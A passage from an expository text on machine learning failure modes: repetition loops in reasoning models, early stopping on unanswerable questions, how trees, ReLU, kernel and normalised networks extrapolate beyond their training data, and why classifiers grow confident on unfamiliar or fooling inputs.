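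On some tasks, models still loop often at temperature 1. For *Circular Reasoning* (2026), Duan, Pang and colleagues wrote 700 problems of kinds that tend to cause loops, including long division and Tower of Hanoi puzzles. One small open model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, looped on 62% of them. Two leading closed models of 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, looped on about 5%, and neither looped on AIME problems. Duan and colleagues found no significant link between looping and model size, whereas Pipis and colleagues found that larger models looped less. The tasks may explain the difference, since long arithmetic caused loops in models of every size and type.

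Counting repeated text also misses loops in which the wording changes. *Solutions to Five Challenge Problems in Enumerative and Algorithmic Combinatorics* (2026) describes an AI system that met an obstacle in a proof, proposed a way round it, and ran into the same obstacle in different notation. Some of these loops lasted hours. The researchers ended them by requiring the system to state what would prove each new approach wrong and to check the approach against a record of those already ruled out.

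### Why a loop does not end

Repetition makes further repetition more likely. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, gave eleven open models texts that repeated a passage up to 200 times, and measured how strongly each model favoured continuing it. This preference rose steeply over the first few copies and then, for most models, kept rising slowly. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *LoopGuard*, attribute repetition loops to attention, the mechanism that sets how much each earlier token influences the next. Parts of it concentrate on the most recent stretch of text, and if that stretch is repetitive, more repetition follows.

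The chance that a looping sentence repeats once more is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the sentence has 20 tokens and each continues the loop with probability 0.9999, another copy follows with probability 0.998, and the loop lasts for about 500 more copies on average. Full sampling always leaves some chance of escape, but top-p sampling can remove it, just as it removed the end token in the two-token example. With a threshold of 0.9, a token with a probability of 0.9 or more becomes the only candidate. If this happens at every position in the sentence, the loop cannot end.

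Under top-p sampling with that threshold, between 71% and 100% of the repeated passages, depending on the model, were locked through the last ten copies that Chen and Wang measured. Under full sampling, none were locked, but a tiny chance of escape makes little difference in practice. When Chen and Wang asked the model Qwen3-4B for structured output such as tables and lists, 59 of 360 responses looped until they reached the 3,000-token limit under the recommended settings. With full sampling at the same temperature, 53 still did.

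A common defence is to subtract a penalty from the logits of tokens that would repeat earlier text. A fixed penalty may be too small. With a top-p threshold of 0.9 and a penalty of 3, a token is still the only one that can be sampled if its original probability is at least 0.9945. A penalty that grows with each copy can eventually become large enough to break the loop. Chen and Wang added a growing penalty to DRY, a widely used penalty that can miss repetition in text with many line breaks, colons or quotation marks. In 1,800 structured responses from five models, the number of loops that reached the length limit fell from 150 to 0.

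Penalizing repetition can reduce accuracy, because some repetition is useful. DRY lowered accuracy on mathematics problems by 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points, since derivations constantly reuse the same expressions. Replacing DRY's penalty with the growing one restored the accuracy, and one loop still reached the limit.

### Token limits and timeouts

The simplest way to guarantee that generation ends is to limit the number of tokens. This makes the whole process total again, because the decoder returns whatever text it has after at most, for example, 3,000 steps. That text may stop mid-sentence or before the answer begins. With its recommended settings, Qwen3-4B finished its reasoning within the limit on only 62% of Chen and Wang's structured prompts.

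A language model that reaches its token limit returns truncated text in the same form as a complete answer, whereas a timeout in ordinary software usually produces an error instead of a result. Interfaces to language models commonly report why generation stopped, so other software can treat truncated text as a failure. Software that ignores this information may pass on a partial answer as if it were complete. A partial answer can still be useful, such as a list with 40 of the 50 requested items.

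When a run reaches its limit, that alone doesn't show whether more tokens would have helped. *State Representation and Termination for Recursive Reasoning Systems* (2026) criticizes systems that alternate between retrieving documents and reasoning about them because they stop after a fixed number of rounds or tokens, with no sign of whether another round would change the answer. For some models, a longer run is itself a bad sign. *Know When to Stop* (2026) reports that Nemotron-4B's responses to hard problems fell into two groups. Those shorter than 2,000 tokens were right 88% of the time, and those of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens were right 0.6% of the time. Raising the limit would probably have helped very little there.

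Some other learned models also repeat a computation until it meets a stopping condition. In adaptive computation, a network repeats a step until a learned stopping score is high enough. An equilibrium network looks for an internal state z that another pass would leave unchanged, and the search may fail even when such a state exists. For example, the equation z = 3 − 2z has the solution z = 1, but starting from 0 and repeatedly replacing z with 3 − 2z gives 3, −3, 9, −15 and so on, with each value further from 1 than the last. Software for these networks normally limits the number of steps and returns the latest state, even if it is still changing.

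### Stopping early when a question has no answer

Reasoning models often waste tokens on questions that have no answer, such as a word problem with a missing number. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) found that people spent about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones. The models wrote at least as much on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones, and probably more, although identifying the missing information took at most about 25% of their reasoning.

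A model may notice that a question lacks necessary information and still invent an answer. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Qwen3 with rewards for declining such questions. Its reasoning then mentioned the missing information in 77.8% of cases, but it declined to answer in only 63.6%. They reduced this gap by training models to state whether a question is answerable before trying to solve it, and to stop immediately if it is not. The models then declined to answer in nearly all cases where they identified missing information. Tsvilodub and colleagues instead used a reward that penalises reasoning that continues after the text has settled whether information is missing. This shortened the reasoning by 44% on average and made the models better at declining unanswerable questions.

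A separate program can also stop the reasoning without retraining the model. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, compiled 102 expressions of uncertainty, such as "impossible to determine". Every 250 tokens, their program calculates how often these expressions have appeared and stops the run if the rate passes a threshold. To set the threshold, it finds the highest rate in each of a set of responses to answerable questions and picks a value that few of these rates exceed.

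The uncertainty rule worked better than a plain token limit. On one set of mathematics questions, a limit calibrated in the same way wrongly stopped 21% of runs on answerable questions and caught 62% of the unanswerable ones, while the rule wrongly stopped 3% and caught 73%. On another set, with generally short responses, the limit caught only 9% of the unanswerable questions and the rule caught 49%. The rule's guarantee against false stops holds only if new questions come from the same distribution as the ones used to set the threshold. Three of the four test sets came from different distributions, yet false stops stayed below 6% on all of them.

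A rule that stopped every endless run would still not prevent most failures. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Guan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave models number puzzles too hard for them to solve reliably. Depending on difficulty, between 57% and 68% of the failures were coherent-looking solutions that contained an error, such as giving the value of an expression as 0.3 when it was 0.6. Another 30% to 40% kept trying new combinations without end, and only a small share repeated the same steps. A token limit cuts off the endless attempts but does not catch the coherent-looking wrong solutions, because they reach their end token normally.

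## What determines the output where there was no training data

A model's output far from its training examples depends largely on its form, because each type of model can continue beyond its data only in certain ways. To see the differences, suppose the training data consists of six homes that measure 50, 80, 110, 140, 170 and 200 square metres (m²) and sold for 150, 210, 270, 300, 330 and 360 thousand euros. Each extra square metre adds 2,000 euros to the price up to 110 m² and 1,000 euros after that.

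Several models learn to predict a home's price from its size, and each then receives the sizes 2,000 m² and −5 m². A building of 2,000 m² might be a palace, which has a price even though no home in the data resembles it. A size of −5 m² is a typing error and has no price. Prices below are in thousands of euros.

### Trees return the average of an edge leaf

A regression tree uses the same chain of comparisons as the digit tree described earlier, but each leaf stores a number. According to *Decision Trees*, in the manual for the Python library scikit-learn, this number is usually the mean of the training targets in the leaf, or their median if training minimised absolute error. The standard procedure chooses the split that most reduces squared error. If every leaf must contain at least two homes, it first splits the six homes at 95 m² and then splits the larger ones at 155 m². The three leaves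 store average prices of 180, 285 and 345.

The decision tree prices a home of 2,000 m² at 345, the same as a home of 160 m², because both sizes are above both thresholds. It prices a home of −5 m² at 180 because that size is below 95. The tree checks only which side of each threshold a size is on. The scikit-learn manual warns that trees are "not good at extrapolation" for this reason. Its first example trains a tree on the points (0, 0) and (1, 1), then queries it at (2, 2), outside the training data, and the tree returns the class of (1, 1).

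A random forest averages the predictions of many trees, each trained on a random resample of the data. *Regression-Enhanced Random Forests* (2019) points out that each tree's prediction is a weighted average of training targets, so the forest's prediction is too, and can never fall outside the range of those targets. For the six homes, that range is 150 to 360. A large forest of fully grown trees returns about 176 for −5 m² and about 347 for the palace. The palace's prediction is lower than the largest home's sale price because about a third of the resamples leave that home out.

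Random forests have trouble with inputs outside their training range, in both real and simulated data. *Beyond the exoplanet mass-radius relation* (2019) used a random forest to predict the radius of planets and then varied one input at a time. The predicted radius of TOI-163 b stayed the same for every stellar temperature below 4,500 K, even beyond the range of the data. In *Regression-Enhanced Random Forests*, a forest failed to beat ordinary linear regression on a problem with weather inputs, where some years were hotter and drier than any in the training set. *Progression* (2024) compared four methods on simulated data whose test inputs went well beyond the training range, and the forest had the largest errors in every scenario.

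A boosted model adds its trees' predictions instead of averaging them. Each new tree learns to predict the errors that the earlier trees left. Every tree is constant beyond its outermost split, so the sum is constant beyond the outermost split across all the trees. Boosted trees that fit the six homes exactly return 360 for the palace and 150 for −5 m².

Unlike a random forest, boosted trees can predict values outside the range of the training targets. Suppose a plain home costs 200, one with a garden 250 and one with a garage 230, and no home in the training data has both. Boosted trees that make one split each will learn to add 50 for a garden and 30 for a garage, so they predict 280 for a home with both, which is higher than any price in the training data.

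One remedy is to store a linear formula in each leaf instead of a constant. If the top leaf of the house-price tree stores a line through its two homes, the tree returns 2,160 for the palace. This is an improvement only if the price keeps rising by 1,000 euros per square metre. *Forecasting with Hyper-Trees* (2024) discusses this remedy and another, in which the trees output the parameters of a forecasting model, so that the forecasts can go beyond the training range even if the parameters cannot.

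### Missing and unseen values

A tree needs a rule for inputs it cannot compare with a threshold, such as a home with no recorded size. The boosting library XGBoost learns during training which branch missing values should take, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. If the training data had no missing values, scikit-learn sends a missing value down the branch that most training examples took. In the house-price tree, the home would follow the four larger homes at the first comparison. Its predicted price would then be 285 or 345, depending on how the software breaks a tie at the next comparison.

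CatBoost's *algorithm missing values processing* describes a different default, which treats a missing value as smaller than every other value. Under that rule the same tree would return 180. So the predicted price of a home of unknown size depends on a software convention. CatBoost also has a setting that treats missing values as an error, which makes the model a partial function again.

Some software treats categories that never occurred in training similarly. If a tree model uses district names to price homes, it has no branch for a home in a new district. *Missing Values*, a page in the manual of the H2O machine-learning software, says that H2O converts the unseen category to a missing value and sends it down the branch for missing values. The home therefore gets an ordinary price, even though it would be easy to check that its district is new.

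### ReLU networks end in a straight line

ReLU is the function, mentioned earlier, that replaces a negative weighted sum s with zero, so it returns max(0, s). A ReLU unit is therefore either off, returning zero, or on, returning s unchanged. As long as no unit switches, every layer only multiplies by constants and adds constants, and the whole network reduces to one formula:

output = Vx + a

Here x is the input, and V and a stay constant until a unit switches on or off. Between switches the function is affine, which in one dimension means a straight line. At a switch, V and a change but the output does not jump, so the network is piecewise affine, like a sheet folded along straight creases.

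Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, use this structure to prove what happens along a ray, a straight line that starts at the origin and never ends. Moving along the ray means multiplying the input by a growing number β. The proof has three steps:

1. The number of regions is finite, because each unit has only two states. The small digit classifier has 384 hidden units, so it has at most 2³⁸⁴ regions.
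2. Each region is convex, which means that it contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points. The ray therefore cannot leave a region and come back to it later.
3. The ray can only move on to new regions, and these eventually run out. From some point on, it stays in one region forever.

In that last region the output is βVx + a, so each equal step along the ray changes it by the same amount, which may be zero. A theorem about high confidence far from the data relies on the same lemma. For a digit classifier, the ray soon leaves the set of valid images because pixels have a maximum brightness, but house sizes have no such maximum.

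A network with two hidden units can fit the six homes exactly:

price = 50 + 2 × max(0, size) − max(0, size − 110)

Above 110 m² both units are on and the predicted price rises by 1 per square metre, which gives 2,160 for the palace. Below zero both units are off, so the network returns 50 for every negative size, including −5 m².

The lemma does not determine the final slope or where the final region begins. Subtracting one more unit, max(0, size − 500), changes nothing for homes up to 500 m², so the new network has the same training error as the original. But beyond 500 m² its predicted price stays at 660. Only the training procedure can favour one network over the other.

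Training by gradient descent seems to favour networks without such distant bends. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained ReLU networks on various curved functions and fitted straight lines to their outputs just outside the data, along directions from the origin. The lines explained more than 99% of the variation in every case. Xu, Zhang and colleagues also proved that, for infinitely wide two-layer networks, the gap between the slope and its final value shrinks at least as fast as one over the distance, so the bound on that gap is a tenth as large ten times as far out.

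These results concern points far from the origin. *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) studies the opposite case, where the training data are very far from the origin and the query is near it, and finds that a very wide network's output is quadratic near the origin. This is compatible with the ray lemma, which applies to finite networks and describes only the far end of the ray.

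### When the straight line is right

Xu and colleagues found that even when the true relationship is linear, a ReLU network continues it correctly only if the training data cover every direction from the origin. They proved that an infinitely wide two-layer network recovers a linear function of d inputs exactly from just 2d well-chosen examples, one on each side of the origin along each of d perpendicular directions. In their experiments, errors were much larger when the training data had one input fixed or some inputs restricted to negative values. The six homes all have positive sizes, so they cover only one of the two directions from zero, and the small network predicts a flat price of 50 for negative sizes.

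In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) separate two requirements for correct extrapolation. The network must be able to represent the true function, and the data must be enough to determine which function it is. The function |x| meets both if the training range includes its corner at zero, and a ReLU network trained on such a range extends it with almost no error. A sawtooth with fifty teeth is also piecewise affine, so a ReLU network can represent it. But a network trained on three of the teeth will not reproduce the other forty-seven, because the training data did not include their corners.

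The function x² does not meet the representation requirement. Rocha and colleagues trained networks on it between −3 and 3, and the networks fitted it almost exactly in that range. The curve has a slope of 6 at x = 3, so a ReLU network that keeps this slope predicts about 6x − 9 for larger x. This gives 27 instead of 36 at x = 6, and 1,191 instead of 40,000 at x = 200.

Networks with other unit functions fail in other ways. A sigmoid unit levels off in both directions. The sigmoid network's output did too, near 20 on one side and 23 on the other, although the largest value in its training data was 9. So bounded units do not keep a network's output within the range of its training targets.

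GELU is a smooth relative of ReLU common in transformers. A single GELU unit grows on one side and fades to zero on the other, but a GELU network that fits x² normally grows on both sides because it contains units facing both ways. In the network that Rocha and colleagues examined, 34 of 64 units grew to the right and 30 to the left, and the output grew roughly linearly in both directions, to about 1,100 at x = 200 and 1,180 at x = −200. Across 15 networks of different widths, 14 grew on both sides. In the remaining one, every unit faced right, and the output settled at a constant on the left, as it does in the two-unit house-price network.

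### Kernel models return to a default

A Gaussian process predicts by comparing the input with every training example:

prediction(x) = default + w₁k(x, x₁) + w₂k(x, x₂) + … + wₙk(x, xₙ)

The kernel k measures how similar two inputs are, and training chooses the weights w so that the predictions match the training targets. With most common kernels, similarity shrinks towards zero as the inputs get farther apart. Far from the training data, every term except the default therefore approaches zero, and the output approaches the default, which is often zero or the average of the training targets.

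For the six homes, let the default be their average price, 270, and let similarity be e raised to the power −distance/50. With this kernel, a prediction outside the range of the data depends only on the nearest home and the default. It starts at that home's price, and its gap from the default shrinks exponentially with distance. A size of −5 m² is 55 m² below the smallest home, so the gap of −120 has shrunk by two-thirds and the prediction is 230. The palace is 1,800 m² from the nearest home, so almost nothing is left of the gap and the prediction is 270. The model now predicts the same price for the palace as for a home of 110 m², and a higher price for a home of −5 m² than for one of 50 m².

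In a radial-basis network used as a classifier, each class's logit is a weighted sum of the input's similarities to the training examples. Similarity is exp(−γ × distance²), where γ sets how quickly it falls with distance. Far from all the examples, every logit is close to zero, so no class scores much higher than the others.

The prediction returns to a default only because the kernel fades. If the kernel grows as the inputs grow, the same sum can grow without limit. In the limit of infinite width, a neural network trained to convergence makes, on average, the same predictions as a Gaussian process with the neural tangent kernel. This kernel measures how much a small training step on one input changes the output at another. For ordinary ReLU networks it grows with the size of the inputs, so the predictions need not return to a default.

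### One normalised layer bounds the output

Many networks apply layer normalisation between layers. This step subtracts the layer's average from each number in the layer, then divides by the layer's standard deviation. The values 2, 4 and 6 become −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and so do 200, 400 and 600. Once an input is so large that doubling it roughly doubles every number in the layer, scaling it up further hardly changes the normalised numbers.

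Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, used the neural tangent kernel to study how trained networks behave where there was no training data. For infinitely wide, fully connected networks with ReLU or similar units and no normalisation, they proved that some training sets, though not necessarily all, make the expected output grow without limit. Adding one normalised layer anywhere in such a network stops the kernel from growing and keeps the expected output below a limit for every input, whatever the training set.

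The limit on the network's output rises with the number of training examples and the size of the largest target. It is also higher when some training inputs are nearly identical under the kernel. Ziomek and colleagues derived the limit for the worst case, so it may be far above what a typical network returns.

Toy experiments trained finite networks, with two hidden layers of 128 units, on points from a sine wave, a straight line and a parabola, using five random starts each. Beyond the data, networks without normalisation continued the trend at the edge in a straight line. With a normalised layer, the output soon levelled off, and the position of that layer made little difference.

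The theorem has limits of its own. It concerns the expected output, an average over random starts, so a single network could stray further. It also assumes infinite width. And it depends on how training finds the weights, which a small hand-built example can illustrate. Give a layer four units with the values size − 50, 50 − size, 150 and −150. After normalisation, compute the price as 150 plus 212 times the number in the first unit. This comes to

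price = 150 + 300 × (size − 50) / √((size − 50)² + 150²)

The formula is within 9 of all six prices. It gives 449 for the palace and can never reach 450.

If the constants 150 and −150 in the layer are replaced with a million and minus a million, they dominate the standard deviation. Normalisation then divides by nearly the same number for every realistic home, and the next layer can undo the division with larger weights. The price therefore keeps rising in an almost straight line until sizes approach a million square metres. Ziomek and colleagues used essentially this trick to prove that, for any limit, some weights that minimise the training loss produce an output above it. The guarantee therefore comes from normalisation together with gradient descent from a standard random start, not from the architecture alone.

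### The same six homes, seven models

The table compares the models on the six homes. The two networks use the hand-set weights given above, so a trained network of the same kind could return different numbers but would extrapolate in the same general way.

| Model | Price at 2,000 m² | Price at −5 m² | Further out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, at least two homes per leaf | 345 | 180 | Constant |
| Random forest, fully grown trees | 347 | 176 | Constant, always between 150 and 360 |
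| Boosted trees, exact fit | 360 | 150 | Constant |
| Tree with a line in each leaf | 2,160 | 40 | Straight line |
| ReLU network, two units | 2,160 | 50 | Straight line, flat below zero |
| Gaussian process, fading kernel | 270 | 230 | Returns to 270 |
| Network with a normalised layer | 449 | 47 | Levels off at 450 and −150 |

All seven models fit the data at least roughly, but their prices for the palace differ by a factor of eight. If large buildings cost 1,000 euros more per extra square metre, 2,160 is right and the five bounded models are far too low. If prices level off, the two straight lines are far too high. We cannot determine which is true from the six homes. For −5 m², every price in the table is meaningless. A bound does not help, since the normalised network's lower limit is itself a negative price.

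Bounded outputs can still be valuable. Ziomek and colleagues give the example of a robot arm whose voltages depend on camera images, where an unusually bright image could otherwise produce an extreme voltage. They also trained networks to predict a structural measurement of proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms, then tested them on larger proteins. Networks with a normalised layer explained 50% of the variation among these, compared with 31% for the network without one. When estimating age from photographs of faces, the network without normalisation was also the least accurate on ethnic groups missing from its training data.

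But the protein test also included XGBoost, whose trees are constant beyond their last splits, and it explained only 27%. Its output was bounded too, so a bound alone cannot account for the better results. Ziomek and colleagues say that stable extrapolation need not be correct, and that continuing a linear trend is appropriate for some data.

Rocha and colleagues argue that a plausible constant is in some respects more dangerous than an output that becomes visibly extreme, because it arouses less suspicion. If an estate agent's software flagged every price above 360, it would flag the 2,160, which may be right, but not the tree's 345.

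## Why models can be confident on unfamiliar inputs

Beyond the training data, a classifier's logits continue in the same ways as the house prices in the previous section, and softmax turns them into a confidence. Researchers have found good evidence for both high and low confidence on these inputs. Hein and colleagues proved that ReLU classifiers become almost certain of some class when an input is far enough from the training data. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) found that networks usually become less certain as their inputs become less familiar.

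### Confidence along a ray

Take a classifier with one input, x, and two classes, A and B, and suppose that A's logit exceeds B's by 2x − 1. Softmax then gives A a probability of

1 / (1 + e^(1 − 2x))

The model's probability for A is 0.73 at x = 1, 0.993 at x = 3, and within six billionths of 1 at x = 10. If the training examples all lay between 0 and 1, the model was never more than 73% confident on any of them. It is almost certain of A at x = 10, where it had no examples, because 2x − 1 keeps rising as x increases. At x = −10 it is also almost certain, but of B.

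Hein and colleagues' theorem extends this to ReLU networks with any number of inputs and classes. For almost any input x, there is a class whose softmax confidence at αx approaches 1 as the scaling factor α grows.

The proof starts from the ray lemma in the previous section: from some point on, the ray stays in a single region, where the network computes Vx + a. Each class k has its own row vₖ in V and its own constant aₖ, so its logit along the ray is α(vₖ·x) + aₖ. Let k be the class for which vₖ·x is largest. Its lead over any other class j is

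α(vₖ·x − vⱼ·x) + (aₖ − aⱼ)

The first bracket is positive, so the lead over every other class grows without limit as α grows, and the softmax confidence approaches 1.

The theorem's only condition is that no two rows of V are identical in any region. Two classes with identical rows would keep the same gap between their logits throughout the region. The theorem covers "almost any" input, rather than every input, because two classes with different rows can still tie for the largest slope in a vanishingly small share of directions.

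Hein and colleagues call the condition very weak and find it hard to imagine a normally trained network violating it, unless its output is constant. A small network's output can be constant over part of its input range. For example, a classifier built like the two-unit house-price network would have the same confidence for every negative size. This is much less likely in a network with hundreds of units that activate in different directions.

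Time is one of the few real inputs that can grow without limit. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) restates the theorem for networks that predict the course of a disease. It reports that, on synthetic and real data, predictions reach their limiting behaviour within practical time horizons, such as a few years beyond the time points supplied to the model. A limit theorem of this kind can therefore be relevant to inputs of realistic size.

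### Why temperature and thresholds do not help

In the two-class example, temperature scaling with a temperature of 10 shrinks A's lead at x = 10 from 19 to 1.9, which lowers the confidence to 87%. But at x = 100 the scaled lead is 19.9, and the confidence is almost 100%. Raising the temperature only moves the overconfident region further out. A temperature of 10 also lowers the confidence at x = 1 from 73% to 52%, although the model has data there.

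A rule that rejects low-confidence inputs does worse. With a 95% confidence threshold, it rejects every input between about −0.97 and 1.97, including all the training data, but accepts x = 10 and x = 1,000.

Hein and colleagues conclude that no technique that works on the classifier's output can identify these inputs, which is slightly too strong for the raw logits. No training example between 0 and 1 gave either class a lead of more than 1, so a rule could reject a lead of 19 as abnormally large. But such a rule would miss unfamiliar inputs that produce ordinary leads. Dupont's chicken, for example, probably did not produce an abnormally large lead, since clear digits get equally high confidence.

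### Models whose confidence fades or stays fixed

High confidence far from the data is not inevitable for a classifier that always returns an output. In the radial-basis networks described earlier, the logits fade towards zero with distance from the training examples. Hein and colleagues calculated how far away an input must be for the probabilities to become nearly equal. Let r be the distance to the nearest training example, K the number of classes, and γ the rate at which similarity fades. For any two classes, add up the absolute differences between their weights over all the training examples, and let A be the largest such total. Every class then has a probability within ε of 1/K if

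r² ≥ (1/γ) × ln(A / ln(1 + Kε))

The bound holds because two logits can differ by at most A × e^(−γr²), which shrinks very quickly as r, the input's distance from the data, grows. With ten classes, γ = 1 and A = 100, every probability lies between 9% and 11% once r reaches 2.64. If the weights are ten times as large, the distance needed rises only to 3.04.

If a decision tree is trained until every leaf contains examples of only one class, each leaf gives that class a probability of 1. In a tree trained on handwritten digits, a picture of a shoe that lands in a leaf of twelve 8s is classified as an "8" with 100% confidence, and so is a badly written 3 that lands there. Every input gets the same confidence, so the confidence doesn't indicate whether an input is familiar. In a random forest of such trees, the confidence is the share of trees that agree, so if 70 of 100 return "8", it is 70%.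 Once an input's values are beyond the outermost splits, making them more extreme doesn't change that figure.

### Fooling images

The theorem applies only to unbounded input spaces, and the space of images is bounded, but models also make confident errors on valid images. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) used evolutionary search to produce images that a network assigned to a chosen class with high confidence. They had hoped the images would resemble that class, but most looked like static or abstract patterns. They named these "fooling images".

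The median confidence of a digit classifier reached 99.99%. AlexNet, a network trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, was harder to fool with static. Its median confidence was 21.59%, although it still reached 99% or more for 45 classes. Regular patterns fooled it more effectively, with a median confidence of 88.11%.

Some patterns contained a recognisable fragment of their class. A "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and a "starfish" had the orange of the animal and the blue of water. Many patterns repeated one fragment, and removing the extra copies often lowered the confidence a little. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that the networks had learned features that separate one class from the others and had learned less about the overall structure of objects. A classifier only has to divide the input space among its classes, so the region it assigns to "baseball" can be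 far larger than the part that photographs of baseballs occupy. An image deep inside that region can get high confidence without resembling a baseball.

Nguyen and colleagues also tried the reject class discussed earlier, training new networks with the fooling images as an additional class. This worked fairly well on ImageNet, where the median confidence for new patterns fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. It failed on digits. After 15 rounds, a quarter of the training images were fooling images, yet the search still found new ones with 99.99% confidence. They suspect this is because patterns are easier to distinguish from photographs than from digits.

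*SPOOF* (Gupta, Adami and Dolson, 2025) tested whether better classifiers are harder to fool by repeating the experiments on AlexNet (2012), ResNet-50 (a convolutional network from 2015) and ViT-B/16 (a transformer from 2020). It also introduced a simpler search that leaves most of a black image unchanged. The table gives the median confidence over the 1,000 classes.

| Network | Static, short search | Static, long search | A few pixels on black | A few pixels, after retraining |
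|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 25.9% | 99.9% | 96.9% | 97.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 28.7% | 79.5% | 98.0% | 99.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | 95.1% | 99.5% | 99.6% | 99.99% |

AlexNet seemed to resist static in 2014 in large part because the search was short. With about six times as many attempts per class, its median confidence rose from 26% to almost 100%. The transformer, ViT-B/16, was the easiest of the three models to fool with static or with a few pixels. The search changed under 4% of each image on average and succeeded for all 1,000 classes on ViT-B/16.

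The retrained networks had an extra class for fooling images, but the search still found new fooling images when given three times its original budget. Retraining clearly succeeded only for ResNet-50 against static, where the median fell from 79.5% to 2.6%. Gupta and colleagues retrained only the last layer and left the features unchanged, so their result is weak evidence about what retraining a whole network could achieve.

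### Drift towards the best constant

In all these experiments, researchers searched for inputs that produced high confidence. Kang and colleagues instead tested inputs that simply differed from the training data, such as sketches instead of photographs. They compared each network's output with what they call the optimal constant solution, the single output that would give the lowest average training loss if the network had to ignore its input. For a classifier, this output gives each class its share of the training data, so ten equally common digits get 10% each. For a model trained to minimise squared error on the six homes in the previous section, it is their average price, 270.

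They trained convolutional networks and a transformer on eight datasets, then tested them on shifted versions:

- CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with added noise and other corruptions
- ImageNet, with sketches and artistic renditions in place of photographs
- product photographs of office and household objects, with clip art and paintings
- two collections of animals and objects, with new subtypes of the same classes
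- skin images from patients in other countries
- faces with added blur
- Amazon reviews by other users

The OOD score measures how unfamiliar a test set is, using a simple classifier trained to tell its inputs from the training inputs. The score is the average probability the classifier gives that a test input came from the test set. It is 0.5 if the two sets are indistinguishable and 1 if they are perfectly separable. For most combinations of dataset, network and loss function, the network's outputs moved closer to the optimal constant as the score rose.

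Kang and colleagues point out a weakness in the OOD score. If a test set contained only one kind of image from the training set, the simple classifier could easily tell the two sets apart, even though none of the test images would be unfamiliar. The Amazon result deserves extra caution because they kept only the reviews that the network misclassified, to make the shift larger. Wrong answers tend to have lower confidence than right ones, so this selection alone could have moved the outputs towards the constant.

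### Why the features shrink

For each class, a network's last layer multiplies the features from earlier layers by weights, adds up the results and adds a constant, called a bias, to get a logit. Suppose that there are two features, that the class "8" has weights of 3 and 0, and that the other nine digits' logits and all the biases are 0. A familiar 8 with features (2, 0) gets a logit of 6 and a confidence of 97.8%. An unfamiliar image with features (0.2, 1.99) has a feature vector of the same length, but most of that length comes from the second feature, which has a weight of 0. Its logit is 0.6, and its confidence is 16.8%. If the features had no effect, only the biases would be left, and each digit would get 10%.

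Kang and colleagues found this pattern in networks trained on digits and CIFAR-10. As they rotated the digits or added noise to the photographs, less of each feature vector lay in the main directions of the next layer's weights. This made the weighted features smaller, and the effect accumulated from layer to layer. When they set the features at a late layer to zero, so that only the biases determined the output, the output was close to the optimal constant. A larger network trained on ImageNet showed the same trends.

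Some of the networks predicted both a value and a standard deviation, and their standard deviations grew as the inputs became less familiar. This fits a drift towards the optimal constant, which has a large standard deviation because it must cover all the training labels. It does not fit the simpler explanation that all outputs shrink towards zero, since the standard deviations would then have shrunk too.

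Kang and colleagues also proved a version of the mechanism for deep ReLU networks without biases. In very deep and wide networks, each trained layer responds almost entirely to a single direction, and features outside that direction have little effect on the output. When they added a bias to the last layer, it depended only on the labels of the training examples closest to the decision boundary. The bias matches the optimal constant if those examples have the same mix of labels as the whole training set, but the theorem does not guarantee that they do.

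Outputs don't always drift toward the constant as inputs become less familiar. Kang and colleagues altered digits slightly in the direction that most increased the network's error. The altered digits were more unfamiliar by the OOD score, but the outputs moved further from the constant and the features became larger. Such a change probably aligns the features with the weights, whereas a natural shift does the opposite.

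The other exception did not involve an adversary. A network that estimated age from faces drifted towards the constant when the photographs were blurred. When they contained impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values, it moved away from the constant and predicted higher ages as the noise increased. Kang and colleagues suggest that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. An unfamiliar input can therefore produce a strong output if it contains a feature that the network uses.

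### Making the constant a cautious choice

If a network's output moves towards a known value on unfamiliar inputs, a developer can choose a training task for which that output is safe. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict the reward for each action on an image. The reward was +1 for choosing the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. The program then takes the action with the highest predicted reward. On a familiar image, choosing a class is better than abstaining if the choice is right more than 80% of the time, because at 80% the expected reward is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−4) = 0, the same as for abstaining.

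With ten equally common classes, a constant prediction cannot tell which class is right, so each class is right 10% of the time. Its average reward is

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5

Abstaining earns 0, so it has the highest predicted reward once the network's predictions have drifted close enough to the constant. An ordinary classifier's probabilities drift towards 10% for each class, but it still returns whichever class is slightly more probable.

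On four image datasets, the reward-predicting networks and ordinary classifiers earned similar rewards on familiar images. As the images became less familiar, the reward-predicting networks abstained more often and their advantage grew. The ordinary classifiers were a weak baseline, though, because they had no confidence threshold. A stronger baseline used classifiers whose confidence had been corrected with the unfamiliar data itself and that abstained below the best possible threshold. The reward-predicting networks came fairly close to this baseline without seeing any unfamiliar data in training.

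The method depends on the rewards and on the mix of classes. With ten balanced classes, the optimal constant is to abstain only if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 0.11. Unbalanced classes can make answering better than abstaining even with Kang and colleagues' rewards. If 95% of the scans in a medical dataset are healthy, always answering "healthy" earns an average of 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−4) = 0.75, which is more than abstaining earns. The optimal constant for an ordinary classifier trained on this dataset is 95% "healthy", so the drift would make it confident on a scan unlike any in its training data.

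### How both findings can be true

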